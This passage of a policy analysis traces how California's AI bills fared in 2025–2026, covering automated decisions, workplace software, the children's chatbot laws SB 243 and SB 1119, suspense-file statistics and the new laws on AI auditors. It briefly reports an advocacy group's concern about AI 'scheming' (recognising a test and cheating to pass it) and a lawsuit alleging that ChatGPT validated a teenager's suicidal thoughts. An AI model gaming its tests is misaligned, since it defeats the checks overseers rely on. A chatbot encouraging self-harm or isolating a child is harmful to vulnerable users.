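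Legislators amended the bill again on August 28. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, covers seven fields instead of fifteen and lets an organisation give advance notice through a general statement on its website. An applicant rejected by an insurer can still find out what role the software played and appeal, but nobody has to test the software for bias, which had been the bill's main requirement. The tracker's own summary, dated September 1, still says that developers must conduct impact assessments, so a reader could easily miss the change.

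The August 28 amendments also left almost no time, because the 72-hour rule for final texts meant the Senate could not pass this version before August 31, and the Assembly would have had to accept the changes at the same late sitting. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) records that the Senate passed AB 1331, on workplace surveillance, by 28 to 5 that day and that the Assembly concurred, but it has no entry for AB 1018. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, also omits AB 1018 from its list of notable AI bills that passed. The bill evidently died on the Senate floor without a vote, a year after surviving the suspense file.

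Wiley's list includes one rule about bias, and it applies only to health care. SB 503 requires developers and users of AI tools that support clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools have a known or foreseeable risk of biased effects.

### SB 7 and SB 947

Unlike AB 1018, which focused on whether software was fair, McNerney's SB 7 and SB 947 focused on whether a person had made the decision. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and from using such systems to punish workers for joining a union or to infer their religion. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, employers would also have had to tell workers in advance that they used these systems, and tell a dismissed or disciplined worker if a system had been the main basis for the decision. McNerney said that hundreds of "bossware" products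 were on sale and that some had led to accidental dismissals.

CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) counts SB 7 as the only one of that year's 29 "cost drivers" to pass the Legislature with its most objectionable provisions intact. Newsom vetoed it on October 13. He said he shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

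SB 947 kept the ban on relying solely on software. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) lists access to data, notice after a decision and protection against retaliation among the bill's other provisions, but no general advance notice. Under the final text, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, an employer that relies primarily on a system must have a human corroborate the result. It must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used. The bill also forbids employers to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

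| | AB 1018, July 2025 | AB 1018, August 2026 | SB 7 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | 15 fields | 7 fields | Work | Mainly discipline and dismissal |
| Tests for bias | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | None | None |
| Notice in advance | Yes | General notice allowed | Yes | No |
| Human involvement | Appeal | Appeal after an adverse outcome | Required before discipline or dismissal | Must corroborate if software is the main basis |
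| Result | Postponed | No final vote | Vetoed | Signed |

The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 to 14, according to McNerney's office, and LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) records the Senate's final vote as 29 to 10. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and its new duties take effect on July 1, 2027. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, warned that these duties would add to existing regulations.

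Employers can reasonably complain that the line between "primarily" and partly relying on software is unclear. Workers worry that a busy manager will approve whatever the software recommends. The law's effect will depend largely on how strictly the state interprets "corroborate". Its limits on discipline and dismissal also don't protect applicants whom software rejects, although hiring was one of the main concerns behind AB 2930 and AB 1018.

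Newsom also signed a companion measure, AB 1883, according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, a review by Alajaji (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The bill restricts workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions.

### Scope, unions and redrafting

Union backing alone cannot explain the different results. A union sponsored AB 1018, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, supported it. Unions had also wanted SB 7. They had more leverage in 2026 because they had linked nine AI bills to Newsom's presidential hopes. Johnson reports that Newsom signed or vetoed all nine, so AB 1018 cannot have been one of them, and the unions did not make it a condition of their support for him.

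Redrafting probably helped SB 947. Newsom had objected to SB 7's breadth, and McNerney's new bill dropped the advance notice requirement, which would have affected every employer using such a system, even those that never used it to fire anyone. The unions' pressure grew at the same time, so Newsom's signature on one bill doesn't establish whether the redrafting or the pressure mattered more. But he vetoed two of the unions' nine bills, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough and that he still cared what a bill required.

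SB 947's narrower scope best explains why it got that far when AB 1018 did not, though the number of fields a bill covers matters less than who works in them. Each field in AB 1018 brought opponents with their own regulators, lawyers and stories about what could go wrong, and covering the government added official cost estimates. Even a bill with a single subject could fail when the state itself had to comply. In May 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 1248, which covered automated decisions by state agencies, on the same day that it released SB 947, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

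Narrowing AB 1018 late did not produce the same benefit. OCBC stayed opposed even though it welcomed the August amendments as "meaningful improvements", and supporters lost the testing that had been the bill's purpose. In 2024, Bauer-Kahan had withdrawn AB 2930 rather than accept a version limited to employment. That version might have been easier to pass than AB 1018, and it would have covered the job applicants whom SB 947 leaves out.

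## Companion chatbot bills: SB 243, AB 1064 and their successors

In September 2025, AB 1018 stalled in the Senate, but another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, AB 1064, reached the governor. It would have stopped companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them in specified ways. The Legislature also sent Newsom SB 243, by Democratic Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, which required notices to users and a protocol for conversations about suicide. Newsom signed SB 243 in October and vetoed AB 1064. In 2026 he signed a third bill, SB 1119, which is stricter than SB 243 but doesn't go as far as AB 1064.

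Both 2025 bills responded to the deaths of teenagers. The staff analysis of the vetoed bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), describes two of these deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot character. A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

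### How SB 243 lost its audits

Legislators amended SB 243 three times in the Senate in March and April 2025 and twice in the Assembly, on July 3 and September 4, according to the tracking site Plural Policy. The July version still required independent audits and limited features that keep people talking, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The September amendments removed both provisions. The table compares the July version with the final one, as described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

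| Subject | July 3, 2025 | September 4, 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Users who could reasonably be misled, and known minors, who also get reminders every three hours |
| Features that encourage heavier use | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
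| Yearly report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and its protocols, from July 2027 |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also some video game bots and smart speakers |
| Lawsuits by injured users | At least $1,000 per violation | Unchanged |

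The amendments removed some protections but added the rule on sexual content. The change to the yearly report was a bigger loss than it looks. The July version would have required companies to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide. The final version instead requires them to report the number of referrals to crisis services, which could make a company look responsible even if its chatbot had caused some of the crises.

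Cost does not explain the cuts. FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* records that the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 20 and released it on August 29, apparently without amendments. Committee staff had found only one potentially significant cost, the extra work for courts if people sued (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025)). The public health department said its existing staff could handle the reports. Six days after the bill's release, floor amendments removed the audits, for which staff had listed no state cost, and kept the provision allowing people to sue.

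The governor's office is a likelier source of the changes. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports, citing two people briefed on the talks, that Padilla's side had consulted the office on the recent amendments. Padilla confirmed that he was working "very collaboratively" with the office and said there would be no protections without the governor's signature. The same seems to have happened that month with SB 53, which also lost its audit requirement.

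### Why children's groups withdrew their support

Days before the final votes, Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243. Mothers Against Media Addiction also stopped supporting it. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), Tech Oversight objected to the weaker notices, the new exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting. It also warned that companies could easily ignore duties that applied only when they knew a user was a minor.

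The groups' main argument was that a weak law could be worse than none. The paediatricians wrote that SB 243 could give families a false sense of security, and that other states might copy it. Padilla answered that the bill could be in force by January. Its suicide protocol improved on having no rule, so the groups' case depended on whether something better was available.

They thought AB 1064, which Common Sense sponsored, was better. Supporting both bills would have made it easier for Newsom to sign the weaker one and say he had dealt with the problem. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan wanted him to sign both.

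Two industry groups, CCIA and Chamber of Progress, came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network still opposed both. The Senate's September 10 list of positions on SB 243 did not reflect much of this change. It had three supporters and five opponents, and the opponents still included CCIA, whose lobbyist had called the bill "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was also listed as an opponent, partly because of limits on engagement features that legislators had already removed.

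The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

### What AB 1064 would have banned

AB 1064 applied to chatbots that simulated a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could not offer one to anyone under 18 if it could foreseeably do any of the following:

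- encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offer therapy without professional supervision, or discourage the child from seeking help
- encourage the child to harm others or break the law
- engage in erotic or sexually explicit conversation
- put agreeing with the child ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- put keeping the child engaged ahead of these safeguards

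The original bill also covered other AI systems meant for children, but Senate amendments limited it to companion chatbots. In the analysis of the vetoed bill, staff wrote that the amendments removed provisions "that raised opposition concerns", while the bill's supporters wrote that Bauer-Kahan had accepted the narrower scope because of "the state's current fiscal challenges". Both may be true, since a narrower bill costs less to enforce and draws less opposition. The Department of Justice expected the narrowed bill to cost it about $500,000 or less, and staff could not estimate the cost to the courts.

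The Assembly first passed the bill 59 to 12. The Senate then passed the narrowed version 31 to 6, and the Assembly approved that version 60 to 8.

### The campaign against AB 1064

Lima-Strong compiled these figures from state filings. They cover all the bills each group lobbied on in the first half of 2025, before the busiest months.

| Group | Lobbying in California, January to June 2025 | Position on AB 1064 |
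|---|---|---|
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | Against |
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | Against |
| CCIA | $60,000 | Against |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Against |
| Common Sense Media | more than $94,000 | For |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | For |

The four trade groups therefore spent about five times as much as the two children's safety groups. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The spending figures above total less than that, but they exclude the summer and any spending by individual companies.

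The opponents also bought advertisements. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads against AB 1064, warning that "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future." The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics, and used over two dozen of them to argue that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms." Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress made the same argument in a newspaper article that circulated in the Capitol before the votes.

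The argument about schools was partly right. The bill's definition covered general-purpose chatbots that behaved like companions, and staff cited the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used as an example. A language model that can discuss anything can probably produce something on the banned list if a teenager tries hard enough, so few companies could honestly call their models "not foreseeably capable" of it. The opponents also asked what a chatbot should say to a seven-year-old who asked if Santa Claus was real, or to a child with a dying parent.

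A maths tutor that never asked children how they felt would have fallen outside AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. In its veto request, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), the trade group CCIA argued that "emotion-based" was so vague that nearly any unprompted question might count. A clearer definition could have resolved that objection but not the dispute over the capability test, which was the bill's central provision.

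In the same letter, CCIA estimated that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. It took forecasts that AI would increase economic output by 1 to about 15 percent and applied those percentages to the state's $266 billion in tax revenue. This estimate rests on the absurd assumption that a bill about chatbots for children would deprive California of AI's main economic benefits. CCIA also gave a lower estimate of about $44 million a year, which assumed that 2,000 AI jobs would leave the state, but it gave no evidence that any would.

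### The veto and the reply

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely and could not do so if the law kept them away from it. He also cited SB 243 as evidence that he had already acted, an argument the children's groups had risked giving him when they let SB 243 pass. He promised to work with the Legislature on another bill in 2026.

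Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). She had argued for the bill on the grounds that companies should make chatbots "safe by design" before offering them to children, as they must with other products. If no existing chatbot could meet that standard, supporters could call that a reason to keep children away from chatbots for now. Newsom's message did not really address that point. He called the harms "abhorrent" but treated children's continued access as something the law had to protect.

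His objection closely matched what TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had been saying for months. Their lobbying may have influenced him, but the capability test alone gave him good enough reason to object. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan was open to talks with his administration about a new bill.

### The ballot measure

Rather than wait for the Legislature, Common Sense proposed a California ballot measure on children's chatbots. OpenAI also proposed one, which largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters, while Common Sense's included new bans. On January 9, 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* pointed out.

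The joint measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media required companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent audits, with the results going to the attorney general (Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*). To reach agreement, the two groups dropped a clause that would have let families sue AI companies. They needed about 875,000 signatures, but both said they might withdraw the measure if legislators acted quickly, according to a news story on MEXC.

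That offer made the measure useful as a threat. Legislators generally cannot rewrite a voter-approved law unless the law itself allows it, so both they and the rest of the industry had a reason to prefer a bill. In an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce praised the new bill for keeping the subject in the Legislature, "where it belongs". It contrasted the bill with ballot proposals that "would have" limited the Legislature's role, which suggests that the Chamber no longer expected a vote on them.

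Other advocates thought Common Sense had conceded too much. In March, EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child safety groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully. They objected to its limits on lawsuits and to letting a company write the rules for harms that families accused it of causing. At least seven families had sued OpenAI by then.

### The bills of 2026

Padilla, whose SB 243 was already law, had two more chatbot bills. SB 300 would amend the section of SB 243 that sets companies' duties. It passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January (LegiScan's *CA SB300*) and by early July was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. SB 1119 was more ambitious and had a matching Assembly bill, AB 2023, by Buffy Wicks. SB 1119 and AB 2023 came out of the talks that followed the veto.

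The twin bills had strong early support. In April, SB 1119 passed two Senate committees without a no vote, and AB 2023 passed the Assembly privacy committee 13 to 2, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan eventually carried SB 1119 together and named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

SB 1119 also cost the state more than its predecessors. Senate Appropriations staff expected "major costs annually" for the attorney general, who would have to report on the audits (California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Companion chatbots* (2026)). The bill still passed both Appropriations committees, but it had an advantage few AI bills have had, because Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee, was one of its authors.

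### Bargaining by letter: the Children's Advocacy Institute

On April 9, 2026, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law sent Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Wicks a letter, *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), taking the position "oppose unless amended" on the introduced versions of both bills. CalChamber took the same position on SB 1119 five days later. The institute wanted a stricter bill, whereas CalChamber had opposed AB 1064 as too strict.

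The institute sent the bill's authors three conditions and draft amendments. The first condition was a ban on programming a chatbot to make a child believe it was an affectionate friend. The bill stopped chatbots from claiming to be human or conscious, but the institute argued that a lonely child could become attached to one that said it was a machine. This was its best point, because the notices in SB 243 rest on the opposite assumption.

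Second, the institute objected that the required risk assessments covered psychological harm only if it was "severe". It wrote that no one would let a toy manufacturer cause children non-severe burns. Third, it wanted the assessments to consider "scheming", which it described as an AI system recognising a test and cheating to pass it. It supported its case by quoting OpenAI's research on scheming and Anthropic's warnings about emotional dependency, which made it harder for companies to dismiss the concerns as alarmist.

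A children's group that threatens to oppose a bill it mostly likes can give the bill's authors a reason to strengthen it, but the group also adds its name to the list of opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) named the institute in the same sentence as CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, and that sentence didn't mention that the institute wanted more regulation. A senator who read only the summary could have concluded that even child advocates thought the bill went too far.

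The institute got part of what it wanted. According to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the final law makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against "emotionally manipulative outputs" that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. The committee's April summary had no such general rule. The letter may have helped, but Padilla's office traced this part of the law to AB 1064, and Bauer-Kahan presumably already supported it. The assessments still cover only severe psychological harm, and neither Padilla's office nor the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, mention a rule on scheming.

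### What Newsom signed

The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 to 4 on August 31, and the Senate voted 39 to 0 for it. Newsom signed it on September 10. Tobey and colleagues report that he signed a second law amending SB 243, possibly SB 300, the same day. Most of SB 1119's new duties begin on July 1, 2027.

| Subject | SB 1119 in April 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
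| Harmful responses to children | Measures that prevent them | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Warning a parent with a linked account | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | After a credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or else give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuits by families | Any violation that harms a child | Violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful responses |

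News reports said that companies would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but Eichen and Leong read the law as letting companies choose between telling a parent and connecting the child to a crisis line. The law also limits the grounds for lawsuits, so a family apparently can't sue over a missing audit or a careless risk assessment.

The law is still much stronger than SB 243. It restores the audits, and companies can no longer avoid the rules for minors by not knowing a user's age. They must determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026), and parents can change the limits.

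The biggest difference from AB 1064 is that a company may offer children a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them, provided it takes reasonable measures to prevent the harm. This resembles the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in SB 1047. It also partly answers Newsom's objection. But a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the new duties, so some may choose to exclude teenagers, which would produce a smaller version of the ban Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

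### Whether public anger changed the coalitions

Senate support grew between 2025 and 2026. The Senate passed SB 243 by 28 to 5 in June 2025, when the bill still included audits, and passed SB 1119 without a single no vote a year later. SB 1119 was much more demanding, so a weaker bill can't explain the added support. Between the two votes, the Raine lawsuit was filed, and attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories sent AI companies a letter warning them about their chatbots' conversations with children.

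The lists of organisations changed much less. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee named three supporters of SB 1119 and seven opponents. Six opponents were business or technology groups, and the other was the Children's Advocacy Institute. Common Sense was on neither list. Only four legislators, all in the Assembly, voted against the bill at final passage, which suggests that most legislators had stopped treating the length of the list as a guide to what voters wanted.

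The most important defection was OpenAI's. After lobbying against AB 1064, it supported SB 1119, saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Anger at OpenAI probably contributed, since it was the defendant in the Raine case and other families were also suing it. But OpenAI had already accepted age checks and audits in the ballot measure, and SB 1119 no longer contained the capability test that the company's lobbyists had fought.

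Anger alone did not get AB 1064 signed in 2025. The bill passed both chambers by large margins within weeks of the news about Raine, but Newsom vetoed it. By 2026 he had publicly promised a bill, and legislators had replaced the provision he rejected. Because both the politics and the text had changed, his signature on SB 1119 is weak evidence that he would have accepted AB 1064 a year later.

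## AI bills at the suspense hearings of August 2025 and August 2026

Across the suspense hearings of August 29, 2025 and August 13, 2026, the two chambers' appropriations committees held 12 of 48 AI bills, or 25 percent, compared with 27 percent of all bills. SB 1119, the children's chatbot bill, is a poorer guide to how AI bills usually fare on the suspense file, because one of its authors, Buffy Wicks, chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

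### Counting the AI bills

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 29, 2025* covers 425 Assembly bills. CalMatters has a transcript of the Assembly committee's hearing that day, where Wicks read the results for 261 Senate bills.

Neither committee marks which bills concern AI, and a bill's short title can omit this. SB 524, for example, was listed as "Law Enforcement Reports" but was about police reports written with AI. The tables include bills on AI systems, automated decisions, pricing algorithms, workplace surveillance and synthetic media, but not bills on data centres, self-driving vehicles or privacy in general.

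| Result on August 29, 2025 | AI bills |
|---|---|
| Released unchanged (7) | AB 316 (legal defences that blame the AI), AB 489 (AI posing as a health professional), AB 621 (deepfake pornography), AB 853 (AI transparency), AB 1018 (automated decisions), SB 243 (companion chatbots), SB 503 (AI in health care) |
| Released with amendments (10) | AB 325 (pricing algorithms), AB 446 (pricing based on personal data), AB 979 (AI and state cybersecurity), AB 1064 (children's chatbots), AB 1331 (workplace surveillance), SB 7 (automated decisions at work), SB 11 (AI technology), SB 53 (frontier models), SB 295 (pricing algorithms), SB 524 (police reports) |
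| Held or postponed (6) | AB 410 (disclosure of bots), AB 1405 (AI auditors), SB 52 (rent-setting software), SB 69 (an AI programme at the Department of Justice), SB 384 (pricing algorithms), SB 833 (AI in critical infrastructure) |

The 2026 table comes from the results of the Senate Appropriations Committee and its Assembly counterpart.

| Result on August 13, 2026 | AI bills |
|---|---|
| Released unchanged (11) | AB 1405 (AI auditors), AB 1979 (AI in health care), AB 2023, SB 300 and SB 1119 (companion chatbots), AB 2392 (generative AI at public colleges), AB 2504 (an AI pilot at community colleges), AB 2656 (notice to public employees when AI does their work), SB 903 (AI in psychotherapy), SB 947 (automated decisions at work), SB 1111 (digital replicas) |
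| Released with amendments (8) | AB 686 (deceptive election media), AB 1609 (customer service chatbots), AB 1883 (workplace surveillance), AB 2575 (AI in health care), SB 813 (AI standards), SB 867 (chatbots in toys), SB 951 (jobs lost to technology), SB 1050 (synthetic performers) |
| Held (6) | AB 412 (copyrighted training data), AB 2545 (a report on AI and jobs), SB 833 (AI in critical infrastructure), SB 1106 (AI agents), SB 1146 (health-related digital replicas), SCR 82 (a workgroup on AI use) |

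In both years, the share of AI bills held was close to the share for all bills at the same hearings:

| | AI bills, 2025 | All bills, 2025 | AI bills, 2026 | All bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged | 7 (30%) | 270 (39%) | 11 (44%) | 341 (40%) |
| Released with amendments | 10 (43%) | 229 (33%) | 8 (32%) | 284 (33%) |
| Held or postponed | 6 (26%) | 187 (27%) | 6 (24%) | 229 (27%) |
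| Total | 23 | 686 | 25 | 854 |

Wicks said that 190 Senate bills were released in 2025, but the results she read out add up to 191. What counts as an AI bill makes little difference to the share held. Including the nine data centre bills on the lists would lower it to 13 of 57, or 23 percent.

Still, 48 results are too few to detect anything but a large difference. The true hold rate for AI bills could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 39 percent. If AI bills had a 37 percent chance of being held instead of 27 percent, it would take about 160 of them to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or nearly seven years of August hearings at the current pace. The lists also leave out bills that failed earlier, such as SB 1248, on automated decisions by state agencies, which the Senate committee held in May 2026.

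Across all bills, the Senate committee held 27.5 percent in 2025 and 26.6 percent in 2026, while the Assembly committee held 26.8 percent and 27.3 percent. If every bill had the same 27 percent chance of being held, four results this close together would occur only about 1 percent of the time. This makes it more likely that the committees work towards a rough quota, which one day's results could not establish. If they do, an AI bill's chances depend partly on the other bills on the suspense file.

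### Why other tallies look worse

Trackers and news reports give much lower survival rates for AI bills because they count all the bills introduced, not just those on the suspense file. MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025) counted 47 AI bills introduced in California that year, of which 17 were still alive after the August hearings. The committees released the same number of AI bills on August 29, although the two sets may not match exactly. The survival rate is 36 percent if 17 is divided by the 47 bills introduced, and 74 percent if it is divided by the 23 on the suspense file. Most of the introduced bills that were not among the 23 had stalled earlier or had never needed to go on the file.

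LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* counted more than 30 technology bills decided that day, but that count included bills on cyberbullying and social media warning labels. The total for all subjects also varies by source. The headline of RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,200 Bills* (2025) gives a figure far above the 686 in the official results.

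### Which held bills came back

Because 2025 was the first year of a session, a bill that the Assembly committee did not release that August could still advance in 2026. Wicks announced "hold in committee" for 55 bills and "two-year bill" for 15, which postponed those 15. Twelve of them were on the committee's suspense file again in August 2026, when the committee released six and held six. None of the 55 reappeared there, so a bill that received "hold in committee" in 2025 was probably dead.

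The Senate committee marked all 117 bills it held the same way, so nobody could tell from its list which ones might still advance. Eleven were on its suspense file again a year later, and it released eight of them, including AB 1405.

In 2025, LAist reported that legislators had killed the bills on pricing software but only delayed those on AI auditors and critical infrastructure. However, the official record for AB 1405, the bill on AI auditors, is identical to that of AB 410, a bot-disclosure bill that did not return to the file.

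### Pricing software, data centres and critical infrastructure

Five of the 23 AI bills in 2025 concerned pricing, and none got through the hearings unchanged. SB 52 would have stopped landlords from using software to set rents. Such software can combine data from many landlords and recommend a rent to each, so competing landlords may raise rents together without communicating. The Assembly committee held SB 52 and SB 384, which covered pricing algorithms more broadly.

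The other three advanced in a narrower or revised form. AB 446 would have barred companies from using people's personal information to set the prices they pay. According to LAist, amendments limited it to grocery stores. SB 295's author, Melissa Hurtado, accepted amendments specifying that it covered goods and commodities and exempting certain insurers and credit reporting tools. The Senate committee also amended AB 325, which addressed pricing algorithms through antitrust law.

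The committees may have been choosing among overlapping bills. If AB 325 also covered landlords who used a shared algorithm, then SB 52, a separate bill on rents, was partly redundant. That would be a good reason to hold SB 52, but it doesn't explain the amendment to AB 446. Limiting AB 446 to grocers might have reduced the state's enforcement work, but it also left all other stores free to set prices based on customers' data.

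The main data-centre bill to fail was AB 222, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have made data centres disclose their energy use and aimed to protect households from paying for the growth in demand. After the Senate committee held it, she said that regulators would be unable to "accurately forecast demand in this rapidly growing sector". Another bill, SB 57, dealt with utilities passing the costs of data centres on to other customers. The Assembly committee limited it to an assessment of the problem, according to the transcript, although LAist counted it as a survivor because it would limit how much of those costs utilities could pass on. Amendments in 2026 similarly reduced SB 1168 to an assessment. AB 93, on data centres' water use, was also released with amendments.

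A year later, the committees released all six data centre bills on their files. One was AB 1577, Bauer-Kahan's new bill on reporting by data centres, which the Senate committee amended and passed 5 to 2. Public opposition to data centres had grown by then, and the new bill may also have been easier to accept than AB 222.

SB 833, by Jerry McNerney, would have required human oversight of AI used in critical infrastructure such as dams and wastewater systems. The Assembly committee postponed the bill in 2025 and held it in 2026. Public agencies run many of these facilities, so cost may have counted against the bill, as it did in the debate over AB 1018.

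### What the committees cut

Counting outcomes treats every amended bill alike, but the amendments of 2025 were often far more damaging than those of 2026. Wicks announced the changes to three bills in these terms:

- SB 7 lost its appeals process for workers, and employers got narrower duties and an exemption for collective bargaining agreements.
- SB 53 lost its outside audits, and its revenue threshold rose to $500 million.
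- SB 57 kept only its assessment of data centre costs.

The committee announced the $500 million threshold, one of the two largest cuts to SB 53, on August 29, though trade groups later described it as part of the September 5 floor amendments.

Wicks called the amendments to SB 11, SB 295 and SB 524 "author amendments", but she did not use that phrase for SB 7, SB 53 or SB 57. The committee can impose amendments, and the difference in wording suggests that it did so for the last three bills, though their authors may have negotiated the changes beforehand. The cuts to those three bills are hard to explain as savings for the state. For example, most of the employers handling appeals under SB 7 would have been private.

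In 2026, the Assembly committee made mostly minor amendments to AI bills. For example, it clarified the meaning of "toy" in SB 867 and removed a reference to another bill from SB 1050. The exception was SB 951, on notice of jobs lost to technology, where it further specified how the notice requirement applied to contractors and larger employers. The Senate committee amended four AI bills without describing the changes, so the comparison between the years covers only the Assembly.

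### AB 1405 and SB 813: regulating the auditors

AB 1405 is the clearest case of an AI bill that failed at one August hearing and succeeded at the next. It addressed the fact that anybody can call themselves an AI auditor, which is a practical problem for laws that require outside audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explained that companies and governments had begun to use such audits to build trust in AI systems. An audit by somebody unqualified, or by a friend of the company, could create undeserved trust in a system.

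Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with the Government Operations Agency, and audits required by any state law would have to meet minimum standards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). LegiList's *AB 1405* also describes rules on conflicts of interest, including a restriction on auditing companies that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Auditors could not disclose confidential information, except in certain circumstances, or retaliate against employees who reported wrongdoing.

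AB 1405 created a fund for the money the agency collected, which the Legislature could use to run the scheme. In principle, auditors' payments could have covered much of the cost. But the Senate committee disregards such income when it decides whether a bill belongs on the suspense file, so the fund would not have kept the bill off it.

The committee held AB 1405 in August 2025. By June 2026, its supporters were promoting it together with McNerney's SB 813 (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. On August 13, the Senate committee voted 5 to 2 to release AB 1405 unchanged. The Assembly committee released SB 813 after removing "contingency language", which may have made it depend on AB 1405.

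Newsom signed both on September 9. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the agency must set up the register by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not conduct audits covered by the law. A covered audit is an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the laws the nation's first standards for third-party AI audits.

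The two laws mainly regulate who may audit, leaving other laws to specify which companies need an audit. SB 1119 requires audits of children's chatbots, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. If the audits also start then, companies could spend eighteen months hiring unregistered auditors.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would be setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. An auditor who works in several states could face several sets of rules. But if California had waited for a common standard, it would have had no control over who carried out the audits it required.

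OpenAI announced its support for both bills in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them, and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. The post cannot have influenced the committee's vote, which took place almost four weeks earlier, though OpenAI may have told legislators privately before then.

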